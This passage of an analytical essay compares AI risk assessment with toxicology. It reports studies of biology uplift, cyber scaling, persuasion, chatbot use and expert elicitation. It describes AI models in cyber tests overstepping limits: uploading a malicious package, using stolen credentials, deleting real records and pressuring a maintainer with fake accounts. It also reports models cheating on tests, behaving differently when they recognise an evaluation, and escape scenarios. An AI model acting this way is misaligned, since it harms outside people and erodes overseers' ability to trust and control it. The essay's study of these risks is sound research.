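The preregistered main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four participants with models and five without did so. The table compares this result with what people had expected and with the results for cell culture, the only core task that many participants completed.

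| | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Rate the researchers had planned for | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Rate that experts and skilled forecasters predicted | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Cell culture, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Cell culture, those who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% (51 of 64) | 62.5% (40 of 64) |

If the models made no difference, chance would produce a main result at least this favorable to them about three times in four (P = 0.759). The result is therefore no evidence of uplift, but it is also only weak evidence against it, because so few people finished. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with models greatly hindering or greatly helping participants. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with completion rates this low,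 the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The team pooled all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that access to AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95 percent interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5 percent probability that the effect is positive. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which makes it less reliable than the registered one, but other results also suggest a benefit. The group with AI access had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the team tracked, and it succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. AI access probably helped somewhat, but a very large average benefit looks unlikely for novices with mid-2025 models.

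Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, those with access to models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without access became more convinced that models would have helped.

The trial also provides evidence on whether people who use models more succeed more often. Among participants with access to models, total use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. The researchers tested the link only for cell culture and found no significant association between heavier use and success (odds ratio 1.39, interval 0.71 to 2.73). They write that this "argues against a simple dose-response relationship". That conclusion is too strong, because the interval is compatible with a considerable effect and the researchers did not assign people to heavy or light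 use. Participants who were struggling may have asked the models for more help, which would hide a benefit.

### A trial at the computer

A second trial found a much larger effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult written and programming problems from eight sets of weapons-relevant biology questions, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four question sets with expert scores, novices with models also beat the experts, who had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI.

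The trial was small. Ten people without science backgrounds alternated between working with and without models, while 47 people with science and programming backgrounds each worked either with a model or without one, usually on a single problem. Everyone knew whether they had a model, which may have affected how hard they tried. Still, the lower end of the interval is far above 1, so these weaknesses probably don't explain the whole effect.

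The two trials used models of the same generation, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so better models can't explain why uplift was fourfold at the computer and perhaps 1.4-fold in the laboratory. The difference in tasks can explain it. Zhang and colleagues counted correct answers, which language models can produce directly. Hong and colleagues counted finished physical work, where a correct answer helps only someone who can recognize it and carry it out. Treating the fourfold figure as an estimate of how much more likely a novice is to make a dangerous virus would be like treating a result from cells in a dish as a result from a living body.

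Evidence on 2026 models is thinner. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, describes a trial in which biologists with doctorates wrote plans for a catastrophic biological scenario. Those with models scored an average of 0.64 out of 1, against 0.37 for those with only the internet, though the graders judged none of the plans fully viable. This extends the finding about written work to experts, who are more likely than novices to be able to carry out a plan. No laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to be public yet.

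### Models that entered real systems

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Four models caused the incidents in seven test runs, each lasting 10 to 34 hours. Each model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a target machine in a fictional scenario. It was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

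Claude Mythos 5 went furthest, registering an account under a disposable email address and uploading a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most programmers install Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model then used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An unreleased research model broke into other people's accounts and stopped when it concluded that they were real. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task.

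Anthropic changed its explanation of these events within six weeks. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) described them as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that the internet they were seeing was simulated. Anthropic then reran Mythos 5 from various points in the record with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model mostly kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the behavior to recklessness in pursuing a task and to biased reasoning, in which the model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

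The revision matters for hazard identification because the July account attributed the incidents mainly to the test setup. Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented them, and it is probably right. But isolation prevents exposure without removing the hazard, just as sealing benzene in a drum prevents poisoning without making benzene less toxic.

In a separate case, UK AISI deliberately gave models internet access for its cyber tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) calls this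 serious but adds that "no real-world harm was caused". Models from more than one developer have behaved this way. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also took unsanctioned actions in these tests, according to UK AISI (2026), and in July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment.

Test runs provide better evidence of cause than toxicologists usually get. A case of leukemia carries no sign of what caused it, but a test run logs every command, so there is no doubt about which model deleted the records. Researchers can also restart the model from any point and change one detail, whereas they can't rerun a worker's career with a different exposure.

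The incidents are much less informative about frequency. The models were instructed to attack something, and they ran without the cyber safeguards that protect Anthropic's released products. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for other cases of similar severity and found none, but in most of those runs the model had neither instructions to attack nor the opportunity. In the British tests the models had both, and such behavior occurred in about one run in five. Anthropic thinks it is unlikely in ordinary use. Exposure assessment would need to estimate how often ordinary use creates comparable conditions.

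People also misuse frontier models on purpose. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including cyber operations, fraud and biological misuse. These cases don't show uplift, because nobody knows how well the same people would have done without a model.

### When the agent keeps changing

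Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial received two new models during its eight weeks, and when the paper came out in February 2026, its results described the previous year's technology. A toxicologist testing a solvent would face a similar problem if the manufacturer changed the molecule every few months but kept the brand name. Regulators sometimes judge an untested chemical by its resemblance to a tested one, but they regard this as weak evidence.

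The problem affects positive and negative findings differently. Capabilities have mostly risen from one model to the next, so a finding that a model can do something dangerous probably holds for its successors, unless the developer adds safeguards or removes the ability. A finding that a model can't do it soon goes out of date. The lack of a clear benefit in the laboratory trial is a negative finding, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

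A model's behavioral tendencies are harder to extrapolate, because they can improve or get worse from one model to the next. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 percent of the time. An assessor who applied the Mythos 5 result to the newer models would have identified the right hazard but greatly overstated its frequency.

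### When a test misses what a model can do

A test can also fail to bring out an ability the model has, which researchers call under-elicitation. The clearest sign is that the models in Zhang and colleagues' trial, working alone, often outscored the novices using them. In the laboratory trial, 40 percent of the participants with models never uploaded an image for the model to examine. More practiced users would probably have gained more. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that what a frontier system can do depends on its prompts, tools and surrounding software, and finds that methods for anticipating misuse "remain immature" for this reason.

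Animal experiments have the same weakness. A study with a few dozen rats at realistic doses would miss most carcinogens, so toxicologists give some of the animals nearly as much as they can tolerate. The counterpart for AI is to switch off the safeguards and give users the best tools and training. Both trials did this only in part. Hong and colleagues switched off the filters but gave their participants only four hours of training. Zhang and colleagues left the safeguards on, and nearly 90 percent of their participants still reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information.

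Sometimes nobody thinks to run the right test. Anthropic's pre-release checks gave no warning of misbehavior as severe as the incidents. The company had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. EPA applied an extra safety factor to account for missing studies of benzene. AI evaluators have no such convention, so a missing test usually doesn't change the result.

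Tests can also overstate a model's capability, because a model may pass by cheating. UK AISI built a monitor to catch cheating in its capability tests and treats the number of cases it finds as a minimum. In one exercise that a configuration error had made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing infrastructure, which set off a security alert. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests after the Mythos 5 incident while it tightened internet access and added live monitoring. The institute resumed most testing around the start of October.

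### When the model recognizes the test

Unlike laboratory rats, frontier models often know that they are in an experiment. The blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Anthropic's own investigations found Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 to be the most aware of their situation among its recent models. In audits of Mythos 5.2, reviewers with tools for reading a model's internal states linked awareness of testing to a concrete choice in 43 percent of transcripts, up from 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports research by a Singapore laboratory that found Chinese models recognize tests too. Such awareness may also become harder to detect. Monitors typically review a model's actions and written reasoning, and UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming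 harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

A model's ability to recognize a test matters only if it changes the model's behavior, and cheema complains that Anthropic gives little idea of how much it does, or in which direction. Other people's results conflict. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task designed to tempt models into cheating and added one line to tell them that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while its predecessor's barely changed. The work took a few days and covered one task, and peralice calls the result tentative. If it holds more widely, tests make models like Fable 5.2 look safer than they are.

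OpenAI researchers found the reverse in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), which compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for made its decisions much better or much worse, depending on whether the description was correct.

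A further complication is that Mythos 5 acted badly while writing that its surroundings were simulated, which could suggest it was play-acting. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026*, recommend counting bad behavior as important evidence whatever the model writes about simulation. In their reconstructions, the model often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it stated that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models. Their recommendation seems right for hazard identification, which concerns only whether the behavior can occur, but it is less helpful for estimating how often the behavior would occur outside a test.

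The usual chemical comparison is with inferring human harm from rats, and it holds only in part. A chemical sometimes harms rats but not people, or people but not rats. But the differences between the species are biological and fairly stable, so researchers can study them and agencies can allow for them with a standard safety factor. Choosing a similar factor for test recognition requires knowing whether tests overstate or understate the danger, and the answer may change with the next model. Hsu and Arnesen's method of checking test results against real use is the most promising way to find out, and OpenAI has begun to track the gap between the two.

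### How far the step carries over

Agencies that classify carcinogens grade the evidence, roughly as known, probable or possible, and the same practice suits frontier AI. Unauthorized entry into computer systems by AI agents would get the top grade. Several models from more than one developer have done it, a government institute has seen similar conduct in its own tests, complete records exist, and researchers have reproduced the behavior. Anthropic, however, found no sign that its models coordinated with one another, pursued goals beyond the assigned task or tried to evade oversight. The incidents establish that an agent can do damage while recklessly pursuing its task, but they fall far short of establishing that a model could permanently escape human control.

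The evidence on biological weapons is less direct. There is strong evidence that models improve written work, weak and mildly positive evidence that they improve novices' physical work, and no evidence from an actual attack. The lack of an attack doesn't rule out finding a hazard. OSHA relied on animal tests for vinyl chloride, and no regulator should want to wait for human deaths to confirm this hazard. But animal tests show the harm itself, a tumor or a death, in a different species, while the AI trials study people and end well before any harm occurs. Linking the trial results to an attack therefore requires an argument about what attackers need and lack. The most useful addition to that argument would be a larger laboratory trial with current models, including people who already have some training.

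Harms from everyday use are easier to establish in principle. Researchers can't let anyone make a weapon to see whether a model helps, but they can randomly assign volunteers to use a chatbot or go without one for some weeks, then directly measure their mood, sleep or dependence on it. They could also assign different amounts of use, which the laboratory trial did not do.

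## What could count as the dose of an AI system

Assigning people different amounts of AI requires a unit of measurement. For benzene, the unit was the ppm-year. AI researchers have plotted measurements of harm, or of something that might lead to harm, against four quantities: the computing used to train a model, the computing a model uses on a single task, the number of queries it receives and the time a person spends with it. The resulting curves differ in how well they meet the conditions that made benzene's curve usable: a stable agent, a common scale, a countable outcome, separate exposures and some reason to trust the curve beyond the data.

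### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to create a model. It puts very different models on one scale, and a developer knows it before anyone uses the model. Researchers have measured persuasion as a response to it. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The models tried to persuade people of a given position, and the researchers then compared people's opinions, measured on a 100-point scale, with those of a control group.

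Each tenfold increase in training compute added 1.59 points of persuasion (95 percent interval 1.07 to 2.13). On this curve, a model with 100 times the compute of the leading models of early 2025 would be only about 3.2 points more persuasive than they were. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) had also found sharply diminishing returns in an earlier experiment with short written messages. The larger models in that experiment seemed to be more persuasive mostly because they wrote coherently and stayed on topic.

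The curve holds up well when models differ only in scale. When the 2025 team post-trained one set of models identically, the gain was 1.83 points per tenfold increase in compute. Among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, the gain was 0.32 points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85, so there may have been none. The reason can be seen in four of the most advanced models, though their compute figures are outside estimates.

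| Model | Training compute relative to GPT-4o | Shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 1 | 8.62 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 1 | 11.76 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 5.5 | 10.51 |
| Grok-3 | about 12 | 9.05 |

The two versions of GPT-4o apparently differed only in post-training, the later training that shapes how a model behaves. In a direct comparison they were 3.5 points apart, as much as the curve predicts from about 160 times more compute. Hackenburg and colleagues also raised a small model's effect from about 6 points to 9 by having it draft at least a dozen replies at each turn and sending the one a second model rated most persuasive. That brought it level with the older GPT-4o, which was trained with about 50 times as much compute.

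Training compute is a property of the AI system itself, so it is more like a chemical's potency than its dose. Training with ten times the compute produces a different model, but doesn't by itself increase anyone's exposure. Harm may vary with training compute, but an assessor couldn't use that trend to determine how much exposure anyone had.

### Computing spent on a single task

An evaluator can give the same model more or less computing to work with, which makes this quantity a better candidate. The usual unit is the token, and the best-measured response is success at simulated cyberattacks. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint project with the security firm Irregular, found that success rises roughly with the logarithm of the tokens used:

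success rate = a + b × log₂(tokens)

Each doubling of the budget therefore adds about the same number of percentage points, b. The institute gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30 percent with 50 million. The budget in that example increases 25-fold, or by about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 points. Models solved about 8 percent of the institute's tasks only after it raised the budget from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

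If the line in this example is extended downward, it reaches zero at about 1 million tokens, which implies a threshold. The exact figure means little, but some threshold is plausible because an agent that runs out of tokens before it has explored its target can't finish the task. Toxicologists have argued for decades over whether benzene has a threshold, but an evaluator can settle the question for an agent with more runs, which cost about $10 each on average even at 50 million tokens.

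Longer attacks show the threshold more clearly. UK AISI's exercise The Last Ones is a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to the institute's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. Across cyber and software tasks, the fewest tokens any agent needed rose roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take, so a fixed token budget rules out the longest tasks first.

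UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that, with budgets of up to 100 million tokens, a later version of Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 did so in three of ten. The institute thinks results would probably keep improving with larger budgets. Both models attacked a small network that had no defenders, and they started with access to it, so these rates do not show how often they would succeed against a real company.

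This is a proper curve with a common scale and a countable outcome, but it isn't stable, because newer models get more out of the same extra tokens. When UK AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, one recent model went from reliably completing 40-minute tasks to reliably completing 4-hour tasks. For models at the frontier, the increase was from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. An assessor would need a new curve for every model and every kind of work. On a set of health questions, for instance, every model leveled off within its usual budget, and the institute suspects that extra computing does little where an AI agent can't check its own answers.

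### The number of queries

A company that serves a billion queries gives its model a billion chances to fail. If query number i has a probability pᵢ of producing a dangerous output, then the chance of at least one such output in n queries is

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × ... × (1 − pₙ)

While the total probability is small, it is close to the sum of the individual probabilities, so doubling the queries roughly doubles the risk. This is the linear no-threshold model again, with a query in place of a molecule. Because the risk grows with the number of queries, small tests can miss rare failures. A model that fails once in a million queries has a 0.1 percent chance of failing during a 1,000-query test, but will fail about 1,000 times in a billion queries.

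*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a way to estimate such failures from tests in which none occurred. Most of the risk comes from a few unusually effective queries, and a small test is unlikely to include the worst of them. But even a query that the model refuses almost every time has a small probability of producing a harmful answer. Researchers can measure that probability by sampling many answers or by calculating the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful answer.

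The method then works as follows:

1. Convert each query's probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which is higher for more dangerous queries.
2. Take the ten highest scores in the test.
3. Fit a straight line, log(1/n) = a × ψ + b, where 1/n is the fraction of queries that score at least ψ.
4. Extend the line to a larger n to predict how dangerous the worst of n queries will be.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in big samples. Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability, compared with 72 percent across all test sizes. The forecasts were too low about a third of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method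 based on a bell curve. The method also predicted fairly well how often different standing instructions would lead a model to choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions.

This kind of forecasting reverses the benzene problem, which was to reason from high doses to low ones. Jones and colleagues start from a small dose at which nothing has gone wrong and estimate what will happen at a large one. This is riskier in one respect, because the harm seen at low doses doesn't limit how much harm high doses could do. Toxicologists working downward have a limit if harm only increases with dose, since low doses then can't do more harm than was seen at high ones.

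AI forecasts are much easier to check, however. Forecasters can compare a prediction about a million queries with the record once the model has answered that many. Nobody will ever be able to count the leukemias that 1 ppb of benzene causes, because they can't be distinguished from leukemias with other causes. Jones and colleagues suggest using the method for monitoring during deployment, when the developer could keep correcting the curve.

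Their experiments covered an increase of at most three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 test queries to a billion would be an increase of six. They expect the line to continue because the extra distance is short on a logarithmic plot, but the benzene curves diverged enormously outside the range of the data, which is a reason for caution. The method also assumes that test queries resemble real ones. People looking for weapons instructions will reword a request after a refusal, and the experiments did not include anyone who adapted in this way. Finally, the response being measured is a piece of text, and the method does not estimate how often that text would lead to an injury.

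### Hours of personal use

In everyday use, the person who receives the dose is also the person who may be harmed, as with benzene. The obvious unit of dose is time. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by MIT and OpenAI, followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. They asked everyone to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day.

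People who spent more time each day using the chatbot ended the month lonelier than others who had started out equally lonely. They also socialized less, depended more on the chatbot emotionally and showed more signs of compulsive use. The regression coefficients for daily time were 0.03 for loneliness, −0.05 for socializing, 0.10 for emotional dependence and 0.04 for compulsive use, all highly significant.

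The researchers did not randomize the amount of use, so this result does not establish a dose-response curve for loneliness. Participants chose how long to use the chatbot, with daily averages ranging from 1 minute to nearly 28, and someone who had a bad month may have turned to it for that reason. The biology laboratory trial, which found no clear link between heavier use and success, did not randomize the amount of use either. Fang and colleagues also had no comparison group without a chatbot, so they can't tell whether the slight overall fall in loneliness was related to ChatGPT or just to the time of year.

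A minute may not be the right unit of dose either. People who used ChatGPT's expressive voice spent 42 percent more time with it than people who typed, but for the same amount of use they were slightly less lonely and less dependent. That advantage shrank with heavy use. A ppm-year of benzene always measures exposure to the same chemical, whereas what a minute of conversation exposes someone to depends on what the chatbot is like and what they discuss.

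In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomized a dose other than time. They varied how strongly a model tried to build a relationship with its user. They identified a pattern in the model's internal activity that goes with warmth, humor and personal disclosure, then added or subtracted it in measured amounts, on a scale from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (extremely friendly). A preliminary test with 297 people confirmed that relationship-seeking behavior rose linearly with the setting. Then 2,028 British adults talked with one of five versions of the model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

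The friendlier versions made people about 6 points sadder on a 100-point scale when conversations ended, and about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who get a friendly version instead of a cold one, one additional person will come to want the AI more while liking it less. They found no discernible effect on loneliness, depression, anxiety or general well-being.

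The effects on attachment peaked at +0.5 and were weaker at +1, where the model's friendliness seems to have put people off. This is a problem for toxicology's usual practice of testing high doses, because testing only the friendliest version would have underestimated the effect of a moderately friendly one. The researchers estimated that the median model released in 2025 was at about +0.28, more than halfway to the peak.

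The same study offers weaker evidence on the amount of exposure. A separate group of 1,506 people had one conversation with the model. People who had talked with it for a month were about twice as likely as this group to accept an offer to say goodbye to it, but the researchers did not assign people to the two groups at random.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) compares long, mild exposure with short, intense exposure, both randomly assigned. The researchers gave 3,160 people a chatbot. One group's chatbot covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, while the one open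 conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

If time were the dose, this result would be the opposite of what we'd expect. Some of the gap may be due to fading. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, 36 to 42 percent of the initial effect remained after a month, but even that much fading would leave 8 or 9 of the 21 points. More importantly, an economic policy may seldom come up in eight weeks of using a chatbot, so people in the covert group may have received very little persuasion. The experiment is good evidence that covert persuasion of this kind is weak in practice, as the researchers conclude, but it doesn't show what ten hours of covert argument would do.

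### Bogen's comparison with forever chemicals

An effect too small to matter in a month could still matter over decades. In *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, Miranda Bogen (2026) compares AI with PFAS, synthetic chemicals that barely break down. Around 1961, DuPont toxicologists noticed that low doses seemed to enlarge rats' livers. The company suppressed the evidence, and by the time public research caught up, PFAS had spread through food packaging, drinking water and people's blood.

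Bogen, who writes about AI policy, expects some AI harms to build up in the same way. Exposure would raise the probability of harm without hurting everyone, and nobody could say afterwards which individuals it had hurt. Her example is software that ranks job applicants. An outright rejection is easy to see, but a system that consistently ranks some people a little lower can do as much damage without anyone noticing. If it cuts a person's chance of an interview from 10 percent to 8 percent per application, the difference is hardly visible after one application, but over 20 applications the chance of getting no interview rises from 12 percent to 19 percent.

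This example meets the conditions for a usable curve better than most. Researchers can count applications and interviews, and they could compare applicants who differ only in the relevant respect. But the calculation assumes that employers decide independently. If they all buy the same software, an applicant ranked low by one employer may be ranked low by all of them.

Bogen doesn't think better measurement will end the arguments. In her account of radiation and chemical policy, "whoever controls the default assumptions controls the conclusions", and she expects AI companies to use the advantage they have from holding most of the data. She also uses risk communication expert Peter Sandman's definition of risk as hazard plus outrage. Experts who attend only to hazard lose the public's trust and can then no longer persuade people with their numbers.

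She concedes that the comparison has limits. The set of chemicals to regulate is reasonably finite and the physics of radiation doesn't change, but new AI models keep appearing and a small change to a model can alter how safe it is. Restricting systems that produce text and images also raises questions of free expression that restricting industrial chemicals doesn't.

The first concession weakens her comparison considerably. Scientists could eventually identify the harms of PFAS because the molecules persist and a laboratory can measure them in blood. AI use leaves no such trace in the body, and a person who has used chatbots for ten years has used dozens of different models. This doesn't undermine her advice about institutions, which doesn't depend on having a dose-response curve. Her prediction that harms are accumulating unseen is harder to assess, because the four-week and eight-week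 trials don't support it and can't refute it. Testing it would take studies that last for years and begin before everyone is exposed.

### Why catastrophic harm has no dose

PFAS harm the people who take them in, but a catastrophe involving AI could kill people who had never used it. A single user might be enough to cause one. Total harm therefore need not rise with total use.

Suppose 100 million people use a model, and each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of dying as a result. About 100 people will die each year, and within a few years an assessor will have plenty of deaths to plot against hours of use. Now suppose there is one chance in 10,000 per year that some user will kill a million people. The expected toll is still 100 deaths a year, but in almost every year nobody dies, so the assessor has no data to fit a curve to. Halving everyone's use would barely help unless it happened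 to stop that user.

Abilities can also appear suddenly. An attack with many steps fails if any essential step fails, so a small improvement at each step can produce a large change in the result. A model that must complete 32 steps in a row without retries, with equal reliability at each, will finish 3 percent of the time at 90 percent reliability per step, 19 percent at 95 percent and 52 percent at 98 percent. Real agents can retry, but the pattern is similar. The later version of Claude Mythos Preview that did well on The Last Ones also completed the institute's other simulated network attack, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts. No model had completed it before, and this one was an update to an existing model. UK AISI also counts the average number of steps completed, which makes progress look smoother and gives some warning, but an assessor still can't infer the next model's abilities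 from the last model's curve.

A dose is also hard to define for agents that pursue goals, because their behavior depends on their instructions, their opportunities and how they interpret their situation. Benzene in the lungs, by contrast, does much the same thing whatever the circumstances. In the Claude models' break-ins, the conditions mattered far more than the number of runs. The break-ins happened when the models had both an instruction to attack and a live internet connection, and Anthropic found nothing as severe when it searched other runs.

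An assessor could count only the runs in which those conditions hold. That is reasonable for the kind of reckless behavior seen so far, and the expected number of incidents probably grows with the number of such runs. It would not work for a model that behaved well until it had a good chance of escaping control, because a million uneventful runs would be no evidence about the next one. Anthropic's investigation found no sign of such planning, so this concern remains theoretical. If a model did behave this way, it might try to escape only once, and nobody could estimate a rate from a single event.

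Quantity can therefore help predict how often people or agents will attempt something dangerous, but not how bad the worst attempt will be. That depends mainly on what the model can do, so some researchers put capability scores on the horizontal axis and ask experts to estimate the probabilities of harm.

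## Expert estimates that link AI capability to harm

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for collecting and combining experts' probability estimates. To link capability to harm, researchers ask specialists how likely an attack would be to succeed if a model could pass a given test, then repeat the question for harder tests. On a graph, the answers look like a dose-response curve, with test difficulty instead of ppm-years as the measure of dose.

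### The SaferAI method

SaferAI, a research organization that works on AI risk management, has described the procedure in the most detail. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, divide it into six steps:

1. Choose scenarios. The researchers sort possible attacks by who carries them out, whom they target and how, then pick a representative set.
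2. Break each scenario into parts that someone can estimate.
3. Estimate a baseline for each part, assuming that attackers get no real help from AI. Incident data and case studies help here.
4. Choose an indicator of capability, usually a benchmark, which is a standard set of test tasks.
5. Ask experts how each part would change if attackers had a model that could solve a task of a given difficulty.
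6. Combine the answers by simulation.

For a cyberattack, the parts fit together like this:

expected annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

An attempt succeeds only if every stage of it succeeds, so the probability of success is a product too:

probability of success = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2, given stage 1) × ...

Each expert gives a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and a level of confidence in that range. The researchers fit a probability distribution to each set of answers. A computer then picks an expert at random, draws a value for every part from that expert's distributions, and multiplies the values together. It repeats this many times to produce a range of possible damage that reflects each expert's uncertainty and the disagreements among experts.

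Errors compound when the estimates for each stage are multiplied together. If the experts' figures are 1.4 times the true value at each of five stages, the final estimate is about 5.4 times the true value.

### A pilot with one stage of one attack

SaferAI first tried the elicitation step alone. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), Murray, Papadatos and colleagues described a criminal group that sends targeted phishing emails to a large American company, installs malware and then steals data or demands a ransom. Experts estimated the probability of one stage, developing and deploying the malware, assuming that the phishing had worked and the group had full use of a model. Professional forecasters in another study had put this probability at 25 percent without AI.

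The indicator was Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles that records how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. The researchers chose five, with times from 7 to 330 minutes, and asked the experts to treat each as the hardest puzzle the model could solve. For each puzzle, the experts had seven and a half minutes to read and make a first estimate, five minutes to discuss one another's answers, and two and a half minutes to revise. The discussion was meant to clear up misunderstandings, not to produce agreement.

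The experts estimated that the group had a 30 to 35 percent chance of success with the models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, and a 40 to 65 percent chance with models that could solve the whole benchmark.

The upper part of the curve appears to be based on the answers of only five people. SaferAI invited 20 experts, of whom 11 accepted and seven answered every question. The researchers then removed the answers of two who had misread the question.

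Those five experts worked in two separate groups, which disagreed about what the puzzles meant. One group reasoned that many criminals have limited technical skill, so a model that solves hard puzzles would help them a lot. The other thought that real malware development involves many tangled problems, and that solving isolated puzzles is weak evidence of being able to do it. On the puzzle that took people 244 minutes, members of the first group settled on 55, 60 and 60 percent. The one who settled on 55 had started at 40, before the group's discussion. A member of the second group had started at 35, only five points lower, so the group that an expert happened to join may have influenced the answer considerably.

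Some participants also felt drawn to raise their estimate each time because the puzzles came in order of difficulty. This is a serious problem because the researchers wanted to learn the curve's slope.

### Nine scenarios and simulated experts

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the full method to nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The nine experts covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on smaller businesses. That scenario alone had ten parts and five levels of capability, so each expert faced 50 sets of estimates per round. The process takes weeks or months.

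For the other eight scenarios, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five imaginary experts with different backgrounds. One human expert checked the results for implausible values.

The estimated damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios with the best models of October 2025, and rose further with models that could solve both benchmarks the team used. In the other two, ransomware against large companies and state espionage, it fell with the 2025 models for two reasons. The simulated experts argued that current AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. They also gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which cut off the very high values and so lowered the average regardless of AI's effect on crime.

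Both panels assessed the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the amount of damage were often lower, by up to 70 percent. When the estimates were multiplied together, the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large with the human panel's figures as with the simulated panel's. The results for the other scenarios may therefore be too low, unless the human estimates were too high. The human answers also had flaws. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline they were supposed to start from, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty.

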